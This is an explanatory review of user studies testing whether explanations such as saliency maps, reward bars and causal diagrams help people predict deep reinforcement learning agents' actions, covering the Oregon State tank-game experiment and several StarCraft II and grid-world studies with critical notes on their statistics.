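# Can people predict what deep reinforcement learning agents will do? User studies of action prediction, explanations and fault finding

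## What is being predicted, and how a study tests it

Deep reinforcement learning is a method for training a computer program, called an agent, to choose actions. The agent tries out actions in a game or another environment, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts a neural network so that its later actions earn more. These agents have matched human players on many Atari games, but the trained network comes with no explanation of why it picks one action over another. The field of explainable reinforcement learning tries to provide one. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers from the field. Since about 2017, some researchers in the field have also run experiments in which they show participants an agent at play, ask what it will do next, and check whether an explanation improves the answers.

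### The basic terms, in one small game

In *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2020) built a game simple enough to illustrate all the basic terms. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map, surrounded by forts, towns and other objects, some hostile and some friendly. Each turn, the tank must attack one of these objects.

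The *state* consists of the objects on the map at one moment, how much health each has left and whose side each is on. An *action* is a choice of target. The *reward* is the number of points the agent receives after an action, positive for damage to enemies and negative for damage to itself or its friends. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state.

Always choosing the action that earns the most points immediately is a bad policy, because a large fort does more damage in return than a small one, and a destroyed tank earns nothing. The agent therefore chooses actions by their *Q-values*. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. For example, if the Q-value is 120 for attacking the large fort and 150 for attacking the small one (invented numbers), the agent attacks the small one.

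At the start of training these estimates are worthless. After each action the program corrects them:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the agent's next action in the state that follows. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and the learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. Anderson and colleagues set γ to 0.9 and α to 0.1. If the old estimate is 100, the attack earns 21 points and the next estimate is 110, the bracket comes to 21 + 99 = 120, and the estimate rises to 102. Their agent made these updates over 30,000 games. Other agents, including many that play Atari games, output a probability for each action and use those probabilities to choose.

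A policy for a game with twenty states could be printed as a table and read. The tank agent instead receives the map as seven grids of 40 by 40 numbers, and feeds these 11,200 numbers into a layer of 64 units, each with its own weight for every number. That makes 716,800 weights in the first layer of one network, and the agent has a separate network for each type of reward. If the agent follows a rule like "leave the large fort alone when health is low", that rule is spread across thousands of weights, and printing them all would not reveal it to a reader. Some researchers avoid this problem by training policies in a readable form, such as a decision tree. The alternative is to keep the network and provide an explanation alongside it.

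### What the explanations look like

A **saliency map** is a picture of the state that marks the parts to which the agent's output is most sensitive. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, make one by blurring a small patch of the frame, running the blurred frame through the network and measuring how much the output changes, then repeating this across the whole frame. Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, paint over a whole object in the background colour and subtract the new Q-value from the original. The difference is positive if the object raises the expected reward and negative if it lowers it. Anderson and colleagues alter an object, for instance by turning a friend into an enemy, and record the size of the resulting change but not its direction. Gradient methods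 calculate how fast the output changes with each pixel. They are quick, but Greydanus and colleagues object that the changes they consider may not correspond to any realistic game image. With all of these methods, the viewer still has to guess why the network is sensitive to the marked parts.

**Reward decomposition** splits each Q-value into named types of reward and shows the viewer a set of bars for every action. The 120 for the large fort might consist of +200 for damage to enemies and −80 for damage to the agent's own side, and the 150 for the small fort of +160 and −10. The bars then show that by choosing the small fort, the agent gives up 40 points for damage to enemies but saves 70 points for damage to its own side. The program learns a separate Q-value for each type of reward, using the update rule above, and adds them up to choose an action, so the bars show the exact numbers the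 agent uses.

A **counterfactual state** is an altered version of a state in which the agent would choose a different action. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Space Invaders, a game of shooting at approaching aliens. In the real frame the agent moves left and shoots, but with one enemy removed it moves right. A second neural network draws the altered frame. One part of it compresses the real frame into a short code and is trained to leave out information that would reveal the agent's action. Another part rebuilds the frame from the code and the agent's action probabilities. To create a counterfactual state, the program keeps the code the same, shifts the probabilities towards the other action and rebuilds the frame. The aim is to find the smallest change that alters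 the agent's choice, but the game might not be able to produce the resulting frame.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses a **causal diagram** to explain an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The diagram's nodes are quantities such as the number of supply depots or of destroyed enemy units, and each arrow is labelled with the action through which one quantity affects another. The researchers draw the arrows by hand, and during training the program fits equations to them from recorded play. To answer "why this action?", the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward and names the beginning and end of the chain. To answer "why not build barracks?", it also traces the chain for barracks and puts the differences into a template sentence, which might say that a supply depot is more desirable because the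 agent needs more depots to destroy more units and buildings. The viewer reads the explanation beside the relevant part of the diagram. The diagram describes how the game responds to actions and is not extracted from the agent's network.

A **strategy summary** covers the policy as a whole, using a short selection of moments from the agent's play. The HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, which *I Don't Think So* (2021) describes, picks out important states from recordings, judging importance by the gap between Q-values. The wider the gap, the more reward a mistake is likely to lose. The algorithm adds the moments before and after each chosen state to make a short clip. A known weakness is that two agents of very different ability can have similar summaries, because they can behave alike in their important states.

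A **verbal explanation** gives reasons in words. A program can fill in a template, as with the StarCraft agent, or a language model can write the text, as in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025). "Model-agnostic" means that the method doesn't look inside the agent's network. Text from a language model can be fluent but wrong, and participants in the 2025 study were asked to mark false statements and bad reasoning in it.

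### Why researchers ask for predictions

These studies are meant to measure a person's *mental model*, their understanding of how the agent works. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they infer it from what people write or do. According to Anderson and colleagues, a good mental model lets a person understand a system's behaviour, and a very good one lets them predict it.

Action prediction, which some papers call task prediction, tests whether a person can tell what an agent will do. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, state it formally: given a policy π, a state s and an explanation E, can the person pick the agent's action, π(s), from a list of possible actions? The correct answer is whatever the agent does, even if it is a blunder, so a prediction can be marked right or wrong, unlike a participant's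 opinion of the explanation. However, somebody who is good at the game can predict a competent agent by choosing the move they would make themselves, without understanding anything about the agent. This is one reason to collect written descriptions as well, as Anderson and colleagues did.

Outside reinforcement learning, the same idea is called simulatability. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020), which studied programs that classify text and tables, defines a model as simulatable when a person can predict its behaviour on new inputs. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) still uses this definition, and counts an explanation as useful to the extent that it enables such predictions on held-out inputs. Much of the careful thinking about how to run these tests comes from research on simulatability.

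### Two designs, and how one can give the answer away

A prediction score can mean two rather different things, depending on when the participant sees the explanation.

In one design, participants first study explanations, then predict the agent's actions in new states without them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) compares this to a student learning to predict a university's admission decisions. The student reads old applications along with the decisions and the committee's comments, then predicts the decisions on new applications without comments. The value of the comments is the student's accuracy after studying them minus the accuracy after studying the same applications without them. Madumal and colleagues use this design with StarCraft II. Participants watch five clips and ask why and why-not questions, then predict the next action in eight new clips without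 explanations. Four of these clips require only a causal chain that participants have already seen, with different values, and the other four require them to combine chains.

A better score here means people learned something about the agent that carries over to new situations. A score that doesn't improve is harder to interpret, because the explanation may have been useless or five clips may have been too few to learn from.

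In the other design, participants see an explanation of the same state in which they must predict the agent's action. Iyer and colleagues show a clip of Ms. Pac-Man that stops just before a crucial turn. Half of the participants then see three screenshots from the clip, the other half see three saliency maps of the same moments, and all of them predict which way Pac-Man will go. This tests whether people can read an explanation and use it immediately, roughly as someone supervising a running agent would have to.

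An explanation shown before the prediction can give away the answer. Reward bars are the clearest example. The agent takes the action with the highest total, so a participant who sees the bars before predicting only has to find that action. Leaks can also be much harder to notice. Pruthi and colleagues describe a worthless explanation that highlights the first word of a text whenever the program outputs 0 and the second word whenever it outputs 1. A reader who works out this pattern can predict every output without knowing anything about how the program decides. Even the Pac-Man maps could leak some information about the answer. They don't mark the agent's next action, but they depend on it because the method calculates them for that action.

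Researchers have tried several fixes. Hase and Bansal use separate examples for explanation and testing. Gyevnar and Towers note that next-action tests have to exclude explanations that name the action, which they consider a drawback because naming it is useful or even necessary in some explanations. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) corrects the score afterwards. It groups the test items by whether the explanation gives away the output, averages the explanation's benefit within each group, and then averages the groups with equal weight, so that a large number of leaky items cannot dominate the result.

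Some procedures are harder to classify. In the tank game, participants predict the agent's action, then see the action and its explanation before moving on to the next decision. The explanation can help only with later predictions, so this experiment belongs with the study-first designs. In the 2025 experiment with language-model explanations, participants predict an action, read an explanation of that state, and then predict the same action again, so the explanation might leak the answer.

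### Comparisons and guessing

A score is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. A *control group* does the same task without the explanation, and what it sees instead determines what the comparison measures. Anderson and colleagues' control group saw the game and the agent's actions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the explanation. Iyer and colleagues' control group saw screenshots, which show walls and identifiable objects that the saliency maps lack, so their study compares two kinds of picture.

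In a *between-subjects* comparison, each participant sees only one version, so nobody carries over what they learned from another. Because people differ in skill, researchers need many participants and should assign them to groups at random. In a *within-subjects* comparison, the same person takes the test under more than one condition, for example before and after seeing explanations. Differences in skill largely cancel out, but people may do better the second time simply because they have had practice. In either case, researchers call a difference statistically significant when a difference at least that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if the explanation had no effect.

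*Chance level* is the score expected from random guessing among the options offered. With four directions it is 25%, but if walls leave Pac-Man only two ways to go, it is 50%. Scoring rules can also change it. Madumal and colleagues give two points for a correct prediction and one for "I don't know", so a participant who answers "I don't know" to all eight questions scores 8 out of 16 without predicting anything. If an agent goes left most of the time, a participant who always answers "left" beats chance without understanding the agent. Gyevnar and Towers recommend a no-explanation condition in every study, partly to check whether people's predictions are near random or biased before crediting the explanation.

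### Other tasks

Some researchers doubt that participants should be asked to predict the next action, and have set them other tasks. In defect detection, used by Olson and colleagues, participants pick out a flawed agent. In failure diagnosis, used in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), participants see an agent do something unexpected or undesirable and say what caused it. In goal identification, used in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), participants say which of several reward functions the agent learned to maximise.

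## The 124-person laboratory experiment at Oregon State University

The tank game comes from an experiment that Anderson and colleagues ran in September and October 2018. They showed 124 students the same 14 decisions by the same agent, with different explanations or none. Before each decision, the students predicted what the agent would do, and at the end they wrote a description of how it works. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) is a short first account of the experiment, and the 2020 journal paper is the full one. The explanations improved the descriptions, but there is no good evidence that they improved the predictions.

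### The game and the agent

The researchers built their own game for this experiment because StarCraft II was unsuitable. By one estimate, StarCraft II offers about 10²⁶ possible actions, and people watching such games can miss the decisions that the experimenters want to ask about. In the new game, the agent controls a tank on a map with four quadrants, and at each *decision point* it must choose one quadrant to attack. At the first decision point, the agent got 21 points for damaging an enemy and another 100 for destroying it. After a kill, the tank moves to a new map with its remaining health. The task ends when the tank dies. This happened four times, so the 14 decision points form four tasks of three or four decisions each.

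The agent learns about six types of reward: damage to enemy forts, destruction of enemy forts, damage to friendly forts, destruction of friendly forts, damage to towns or cities, and destruction of towns or cities. For each type c, a separate network estimates Q_c(s, a), the future reward of that type alone. The total is the sum:

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

Each network learns by the update rule given earlier. Because the agent makes only one move, all six updates use the same next action a′, so they add up to the ordinary update for the total.

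*How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024) gives the real totals for the first decision point: 31, −28, −284 and −313. That map had two enemies and two friends, so the two very low totals presumably belong to the friends. The reward-bar display splits each total into six parts, making 24 bars for one decision.

The trained agent also has a flaw, which Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia" and treat as a kind of bug. During training it chose 90% of its moves at random at first and 10% by the end, and some of these hit friends. Since a′ in the update rule can be a random move, the estimates came to include the penalty for future accidents. The random moves stopped after training, and the agent then seemed to attack friends only when it had no other option. But the estimates didn't change, so the bars for harm to friends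 were often strongly negative even for an attack on an enemy. This makes survival look worse than it is, because a tank that lives longer has more chances to hit its friends.

Each saliency map covers one action, one type of reward and one property of the objects. The program makes it as follows:

1. It picks one of five properties: health, size, friend or enemy, city or fort, and the presence of a tank.
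2. It changes that property for one object and leaves the rest of the state alone. A big fort becomes small, a friend becomes an enemy, a city becomes a fort, or a tank disappears. For health, the program tries both 30% more and 30% less.
3. It runs the altered state through the network and takes the absolute difference, |Q_c(altered state, a) − Q_c(s, a)|. For health it keeps the larger of the two differences.
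4. It writes this number at the object's position on the map, repeats the procedure for every other relevant object, and puts zero everywhere else.
5. It divides everything by the largest value found for that reward type and property in 16,855 games, and colours the result on a scale from black through red, orange and yellow to white.

In an example with invented numbers, the estimate for damage to enemy forts is 80, and it drops to 20 when the program changes an enemy fort to a friendly one. The difference is 60. If the largest recorded difference is 120, the fort gets a value of 0.5, in the middle of the scale. It would get the same colour if the estimate had risen by 60 to 140.

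### Four groups and fourteen decisions

The researchers recruited students who weren't majoring in computer science and had never taken an AI course. About half studied engineering, and 78% had played real-time strategy games for at least ten hours. Of the four groups of about 30 people, one saw no explanations, one saw saliency maps, one saw reward bars and one saw both. The researchers randomly assigned each session, rather than each person, to a group, and the 55 sessions had between one and six participants. This randomisation is slightly weaker, because anything unusual about a session affects everyone in it.

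Each session lasted about two hours and began with a 20-minute tutorial and three practice decisions. The researchers told participants that saliency maps were "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", and that reward bars were the AI's prediction of its future score. Then came the 14 decision points, always in the same order of events:

1. The participant saw the map and nothing else.
2. The participant clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why.
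3. The participant saw what the agent did, along with the explanation for their group.

They had 12 minutes for the first decision and 8 minutes for each of the others.

### Describing the agent

After the last decision, participants responded to the prompt "Please describe the steps in the agent's approach or method." Anderson and colleagues marked the answers out of 100, with 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large and healthy targets. Subtler observations could earn an extra 5 or 10 points. The researchers deducted between 2 and 15 points for mistakes, including 15 for the false claim that the agent tries to preserve its own tank. Two researchers independently marked a fifth of the answers and reached 90.2% agreement, and one of them then marked the rest.

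The group with both explanations wrote better descriptions than the group with none (F = 8.37, p = 0.005). F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and p is the probability of an F at least this large if the explanations had no effect. The sums of squares in the published table imply that the two averages differed by about 23 points, with a standard deviation of about 31 points within groups. The effect is sizeable, although the groups' scores overlapped a lot.

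However, this test compares only two of the four groups. Four groups make six possible pairs, and having more pairs to choose from makes it easier to find a significant difference by luck. Multiplying the p-value by six, a strict correction for this, gives about 0.03, so the result is still significant. But it doesn't establish the abstract's claim that the combined explanation "was needed" to improve on no explanation. Showing that the combined explanation is better than reward bars alone would require a significant difference between those two groups, and the researchers don't report one.

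The researchers also pooled the groups to look at each type of explanation separately. Participants who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, wrote better descriptions on average than those who didn't (F = 6.45, p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps gave F = 3.00 and p = 0.086, which the researchers call marginally significant, though it isn't significant at the usual 5% threshold.

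The contents of the descriptions also differed. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent maximises its long-term score, 36 had seen reward bars. The tutorial may explain part of this big difference. The researchers had told these participants that the bars showed predicted score, so writing "it maximises its score", which earned 25 points, comes close to repeating the instructions.

The paranoia is a better test because nobody had mentioned it. Only eight people described it, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, the chance that all eight would come from the half of the sample who saw them would be about 1 in 256. The participant who gave the highest-scoring answer in the experiment had seen both explanations, and wrote that by the third decision the agent put a positive value on its own destruction because it gave so much weight to possible harm to its allies.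 So the bars could reveal the flaw, but only about one in eight of the people who saw them described it.

Saliency maps helped less, if at all. Fifteen people noticed that the agent behaves differently when it is about to die, for example by attacking whatever target it can damage most, and ten of the fifteen had seen saliency maps. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven.

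### Predicting the agent

Participants got one point for a correct prediction and none for a wrong one. Chance level is 25%, though anyone who has worked out that the agent spares its friends can do better than that. Accuracy varied enormously from one decision to the next, and Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group improved over time. These are the decision points they singled out:

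| Decision points | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5, 13 | Easy decisions. At 3 and 5 there was only one enemy on the map | At least 75% correct in the group with no explanation |
| 6, 9, 11 | Several possible targets | The group with no explanation did best and the group with both did worst |
| 4, 7 | The agent ignored an enemy tank and attacked something else | Low accuracy, but the groups with reward bars did best |
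| 10, 12 | The agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies | 25% or less in every group |

All 30 people in the reward-bar group predicted the wrong target at point 10. Random guessing would produce this result less than once in 5,000 tries, so they weren't guessing at random. They had reasons that seemed good to them but led them to the wrong target. One participant, for example, expected an attack on the big fort with the lowest health.

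The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from the decisions involving enemy tanks. At points 4 and 7 a tank was threatening the agent's friends, and many participants expected the agent to attack it, either because it was dangerous or because it was nearly dead. But the agent attacked tanks only when there was nothing else to attack, probably because none of the six reward types is for damaging them. Participants who saw reward bars had some chance of noticing this, and one of them wrote that destroying an enemy base earns more points than destroying a tank.

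But the advantage was small. The published figures for point 4 are also inconsistent. The paper reports that 77% of participants got it wrong, which would leave about 28 correct, but it counts only 19 correct predictions, 68% of them from people with reward bars. Perhaps 19 is the number of people with reward bars among the 28, which would also be 68%. Even on this more favourable reading, only about three in ten people with reward bars predicted the attack.

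Across all 14 decisions, no type of explanation worked best. The saliency group predicted most accurately on five decisions, and one of the two groups with reward bars did so on another five. Anderson and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it was unclear whether the bars had helped people predict. A year later, much the same team (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) wrote in *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* that reward bars helped prediction more than saliency maps did, although results in every group were highly inconsistent.

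A later reanalysis confirms that the 2020 wording fits the data better. Koujalgi and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the original study, suspected that marking predictions only as right or wrong was hiding a difference, because it treats small and large mistakes the same. They therefore gave partial credit in two ways. *Loss in value* is the Q-value of the agent's action minus the Q-value of the predicted one. At the first decision point, predicting the agent's second choice gives a loss of 31 − (−28) = 59, and predicting its third choice gives a loss of 31 − (−284) = 315. *Loss in rank* is the number of places between the two actions in the agent's ranking, so the same mistakes give losses of 1 and 2. They added up each person's losses over the 14 decisions and found no significant difference between the four groups by value (p = 0.87) or by rank (p = 0.59).

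Explanations may still have an effect, since an experiment with about 30 people in each group could easily miss a modest one. Effects in opposite directions could also cancel out in the total, which is what Anderson and colleagues think happened. They may be right, but they chose the interesting decision points after seeing the results, and with 14 points and four groups some patterns will appear by chance. For example, at points 6, 9 and 11 the group with no explanation came first and the group with both explanations came last. If the groups finished in a random order at every point, this pattern would appear at three or more of the 14 points about one time in ten.

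### Too much information, and other reasons for the low scores

The researchers attribute the results at points 6, 9 and 11 to overload, and there is fairly good evidence that people given both explanations were overloaded. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* estimates how long this group should have taken by adding the extra time people spent on saliency maps and the extra time people spent on reward bars to the time taken by the group with no explanations. The group with both took longer than this sum at every decision point. It also accounted for 63% of the cases in which someone ran out of time. One member complained that it was "confusing all around to figure out the main factor for movement".

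Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire with 21-point scales for factors such as mental demand and time pressure. Those who saw reward bars, with or without saliency maps, reported more mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = 0.007), by about half a standard deviation. The group with both explanations reported more time pressure than would be expected from the other groups' ratings (p = 0.015, on what appears to be a one-sided test).

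Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the saliency group saw only one row of five maps, for the action the agent chose, while the group with both explanations could look at up to four rows. The extra time and pressure might therefore come from the number of maps and have little to do with combining two kinds of explanation. The researchers didn't track eye movements, so they can't tell how many maps people looked at.

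It's also not entirely obvious how overload would spoil a prediction, because no explanation was on the screen when participants made their choice. Any confusion had to come from what they remembered of earlier explanations. There are signs of this in the reasons people gave at point 6. One participant with both explanations tried to rank the agent's own health, friend-or-enemy status and the enemies' health by importance, and picked the wrong target. A participant with no explanations picked the enemy with the lowest health and was right.

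Reward bars seem to have changed what people paid attention to. The researchers sorted the written reasons by the information people used, and found that some participants were predicting the next *explanation*. They imagined which action would have the tallest bars, then chose that action. People in the reward-bar group did this at an average of 3.5 of the 14 decisions, compared with 3.3 for people with both explanations and 1.0 for those with saliency maps alone (p = 0.00005). In the group with both, 91% of the imagined explanations were about the bars alone.

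This strategy is good in principle, since the agent chooses the action with the highest total, but it requires someone to estimate the output of six neural networks for a map they have never seen. The reward-bar group also mentioned the current state of the game less often than the others, at 9.1 decisions out of 14, compared with 11.6 for the group with no explanation. The bars were some distance from the map on the screen, and the researchers speculate that participants may have spent their limited time looking at the wrong part of it.

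### Why better descriptions did not bring better predictions

Participants who received the combined explanation gave significantly better descriptions than those who received no explanation, but they had the lowest accuracy of any group at three decision points. This is odd if both tests measure a single mental model.

Part of the answer is that the marking scheme rewards knowing the agent's general tendencies, while a correct prediction depends on how those tendencies trade off numerically on a particular map. The scheme's four ideas are true of the agent in general, but they seldom determine which of several enemies it will attack next, and they are sometimes misleading. At point 6, one reason given by the participant with both explanations was that the agent "attacks enemies with more HP" (health points). As a general rule in a description, this would have earned 12.5 points. The participant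 with no explanations predicted correctly because the target had the lowest health, but stating that as a general rule would have lost 5 points.

Experience with games also had different effects on the two scores. In the group with no explanation, people who had played strategy games wrote better descriptions (a correlation of 0.44, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). That advantage disappeared in the two groups with reward bars. For predictions, gaming experience made practically no difference in any group, with an overall correlation of 0.05. This is somewhat surprising, because experienced players should do better if people predict an agent by choosing the move they would make themselves. Perhaps this agent didn't choose the moves a sensible player would, or ten hours of play is too low a threshold for experience.

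A description can also show knowledge that a prediction score doesn't measure. Someone who understands the agent's paranoia knows something important about how it was trained and how reliable its estimates are. But on most maps the agent would attack an enemy with or without this flaw, so a participant can predict the attack without knowing that the flaw exists.

The evidence comes from comparing groups, so it does not show that the two scores diverge for individuals. The researchers warn that 14 decisions at 8 minutes each may be too few and too short for people to form a good mental model, and that their results might not hold in more complex games. The displays would also be harder to read in such games, since four actions already required 24 bars. In their next studies, Dodge and colleagues switched to an agent that plans ahead using a learned model of the game, and eventually asked participants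 to find flaws in its reasoning.

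## Other experiments on predicting the next action

In the Oregon State University experiment, explanations did not measurably improve students' predictions of the tank agent's actions. Several other teams have reported better results, with different explanations and mostly simpler decisions. Madumal and colleagues described one of the larger experiments, which used StarCraft II, in a 2019 preprint.

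### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

The agent plays a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions: building supply depots, building barracks, training marines and attacking. Nine numbers describe the state, including how many depots, barracks and units the agent has.

Madumal and colleagues call their causal diagram an *action influence model*. It has a separate equation for each pairing of a quantity with an action that affects it. For instance, the equation

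own units = F(depots, barracks)

applies only when the agent trains marines. The program fits the equations by regression, and each recorded action updates only the equations that belong to it.

Suppose the agent has 1 depot, 2 barracks and 22 units, and has already destroyed 10 enemy units and 7 enemy buildings. It builds another depot, and a participant asks why it didn't build barracks. The program works out the answer like this:

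1. It follows the arrows from the agent's action to the rewards. Depots affect the number of units, and the number of units affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys.
2. It does the same for barracks, which also affect the number of units and, through it, the destruction of the enemy.
3. It estimates what the state would have to look like for barracks to be the right choice. Here the agent would need 3 depots, and everything else could stay the same.
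4. It discards whatever is the same in both cases, which leaves only the number of depots: 1 in reality, 3 in the imagined state.
5. It fills in a template sentence, to the effect that a depot is more desirable because the agent needs more depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings.

The finished sentence leaves out the numbers 1 and 3. Participants can learn from it that depots come first, but not how many the agent will build before it switches to barracks, which they would want to know when predicting its next action.

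The researchers recruited 120 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and divided them evenly into four groups. One group saw only the gameplay video. Another received "relevant-variable" explanations, an older method with sentences of the form "action A is likely to increase variable P". The third group received the causal explanations described above, which the researchers call abstract. The last received a detailed version whose diagram also includes the smaller steps that make up each action. No participant could see explanations during the eight test clips.

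| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract causal | 10.90 | 68% |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 63% |
| Relevant-variable | 8.97 | 56% |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 53% |

The scores in the middle column include half marks for "I don't know". The researchers also rescored the test with no marks for that answer, which gave the percentages on the right. The averages hardly changed, so people must have chosen "I don't know" very rarely.

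The abstract version did significantly better than no explanation (p = 0.006) and relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034), after a correction for comparing several pairs of groups. These two p-values are from the paper's table of comparisons, but its running text swaps them. The detailed version did not differ significantly from no explanation (p = 0.097). It also did not differ significantly from the abstract version (p = 0.735), so there is no reason to think that the extra detail did any harm.

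A rise from 53% to 68% is about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight. How impressive this is depends on the chance level, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the three possible answers for each clip included "I don't know". If they did, guessing between the other two would be right half the time, and the group with no explanation did little better than that. If they didn't, the chance level is 33%, and this group already understood something about the agent from the video.

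It's also unclear whether participants learned about the agent or about the game. A follow-up paper concedes that the equations explain why an action would be a good idea rather than why the agent chose it. Participants rated their StarCraft II experience at only 2.02 out of 5 on average. Someone who learns from the explanations that an army depends on depots and barracks can make sensible guesses about what any competent player will do. The researchers found no correlation between StarCraft II experience and scores (p = 0.45), but this may be weak evidence that participants learned about the agent. The study used a cut-down version that differs from the real game, so experienced players may have had little advantage.

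Two other results suggest that people could have learned more from the explanations than they did. In the abstract causal group, participants who asked more questions didn't score significantly higher (p = 0.33). In a separate computer test, the researchers used the equations to estimate each quantity, found the one furthest from its actual value, and predicted the action attached to it. This crude rule was right 94.7% of the time, though the comparison with 68% in the human test is only rough because the states were different.

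### Adding the action that comes after

The follow-up, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), began by asking 30 participants to explain what the StarCraft II agent was doing. They wrote 240 explanations and often mentioned a later action, for instance that the agent needed barracks so that it could train soldiers. References to future actions were the third most common element, after the agent's actions and features of the state. Psychologists call this structure an *opportunity chain*, in which A enables B and B causes C.

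The researchers therefore made two changes to their method. They trained a small decision tree to copy the agent's choices, so that explanations draw on a model of the agent as well as a model of the game. They also trained a second network to predict the *distal* action, their term for the later action that the current one makes possible.

When an agent trains a marine instead of building barracks, the old explanation is that its goal is to have more units so it can destroy the enemy. The new explanation is that the agent has fewer than the optimal 18 units, and that training a marine enables it to attack. This is far more useful for making predictions because it includes the threshold missing from the depot example and the action that follows.

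Ninety people took part, again through Mechanical Turk. Each went through three scenarios, one with no explanation, one with causal explanations and one with distal explanations, in varying combinations. In every scenario they watched clips and asked questions, then answered four questions about new clips without explanations. They could choose one of three actions or "I don't know", so picking an action at random would be right 33% of the time.

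| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a base and destroy the enemy's | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Find a missing unit and bring it back | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build structures together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper also gives 50% for causal explanations in the first scenario, but the test statistic printed beside that figure fits 53%.)

The most striking result came from the third scenario, where participants were asked "What would you do next?" and the correct answer was the action that best supported the agent. This question didn't test whether people could predict the agent's actions. The large gain suggests instead that distal explanations are good instructions for a shared task.

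In the other two scenarios, people did predict the agent, and they did better with distal explanations than with none. The researchers' main test treats the 120 answers in each cell of the table as independent, although each person gave four of them, which makes differences look more certain than they are. Their second test, on each person's score, is safer and gives p < 0.001 for the base-building scenario and p = 0.010 for the rescue. Neither test showed a significant advantage of distal over causal explanations in either scenario.

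The older causal explanations did less well on the safer test, with p = 0.056 for base-building and p = 0.169 for the rescue. Still, the base-building scenario closely resembles the 2019 experiment, and the gap between causal explanations and no explanation was 15 percentage points in both. Similar results from two separate samples are fairly good evidence that these explanations help people predict this sort of agent. The scores depend heavily on which clips the researchers pick, as the difference in overall accuracy illustrates (53% with no explanation in 2019, 38% in 2020).

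Both versions depend on a hand-drawn causal diagram. Drawing one is manageable with nine quantities and four actions, but the researchers acknowledge it may be infeasible for larger problems.

### Which objects the agent avoids

In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues, 2022), participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down. The agent, a red triangle, had to reach a green square in a small grid. Some of the coloured shapes along the way were dangerous, and participants didn't know which.

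The explanations come from extra networks called *influence predictors*, one for each source of reward. Here there are two, one for the goal and one for the dangerous shapes. For a source c, the network learns the value

U_c(s, a) = |r_c| + γ × max U_c(s′, a′)

where r_c is the reward from that source alone, and the maximum is over the possible next actions a′. This is similar to the reward decomposition in the tank game, with two differences. The absolute value turns a penalty into a positive number, so U_c measures how strong an influence is and not whether it is good or bad. And each network assumes the next action that would maximise its own value, whereas the tank's six networks all used the same next action. As a result, these numbers don't add up to the agent's Q-value. When the researchers combined the two by subtracting the negative influence from the positive one, the best-scoring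 action matched the agent's choice 72% of the time. At places where an influence was strong, the agreement rose above 90%.

To explain a decision, the program simulates the path the agent will take and the path the user expected, and averages each influence along each path. If the influence of the dangerous shapes is stronger along the expected path, the explanation is that this path passes near the dangerous blue obstacles and the agent's path "feels safer".

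The 81 participants, recruited online, each made three predictions. Whichever direction a participant chose first, the program made the shapes on that route dangerous, so everyone's first prediction was wrong. The same shapes stayed dangerous for the other two predictions, and only those two counted. After each prediction, participants saw the correct direction and, in three of the four groups, an explanation, which could help only with later predictions. One group got the experiential explanations, another got a heat map of the agent's expected reward at every position, and a third got the average Q-values of the two paths, for instance 9.85 for going up and 9.69 for going down. The fourth group saw only the correct direction.

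In the experiential group, 86% got both predictions right, compared with 67% for the Q-values, 63% for the heat map and 55% for no explanation. Random guessing would get both right 25% of the time. Only the difference between the experiential and no-explanation groups was significant (p < 0.05), and that result is fragile. The percentages imply that 18 of 21 people in the experiential group and 11 of 20 in the no-explanation group got both right. An exact test on these counts gives p ≈ 0.04 before correcting for comparisons between several groups, and a single test across all four groups gives p ≈ 0.19.

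If the effect is real, a simple explanation is that participants only need to know which colour is dangerous. The experiential explanation gives this fact explicitly, while people have to infer it from the heat map or the Q-values. In their written reasons, 71% of the experiential group relied on the kinds of information in their explanation, such as colours and safety, while only 21% of the heat-map group and 28% of the Q-value group used theirs. The others mostly relied on what the agent had done before or where the goal was.

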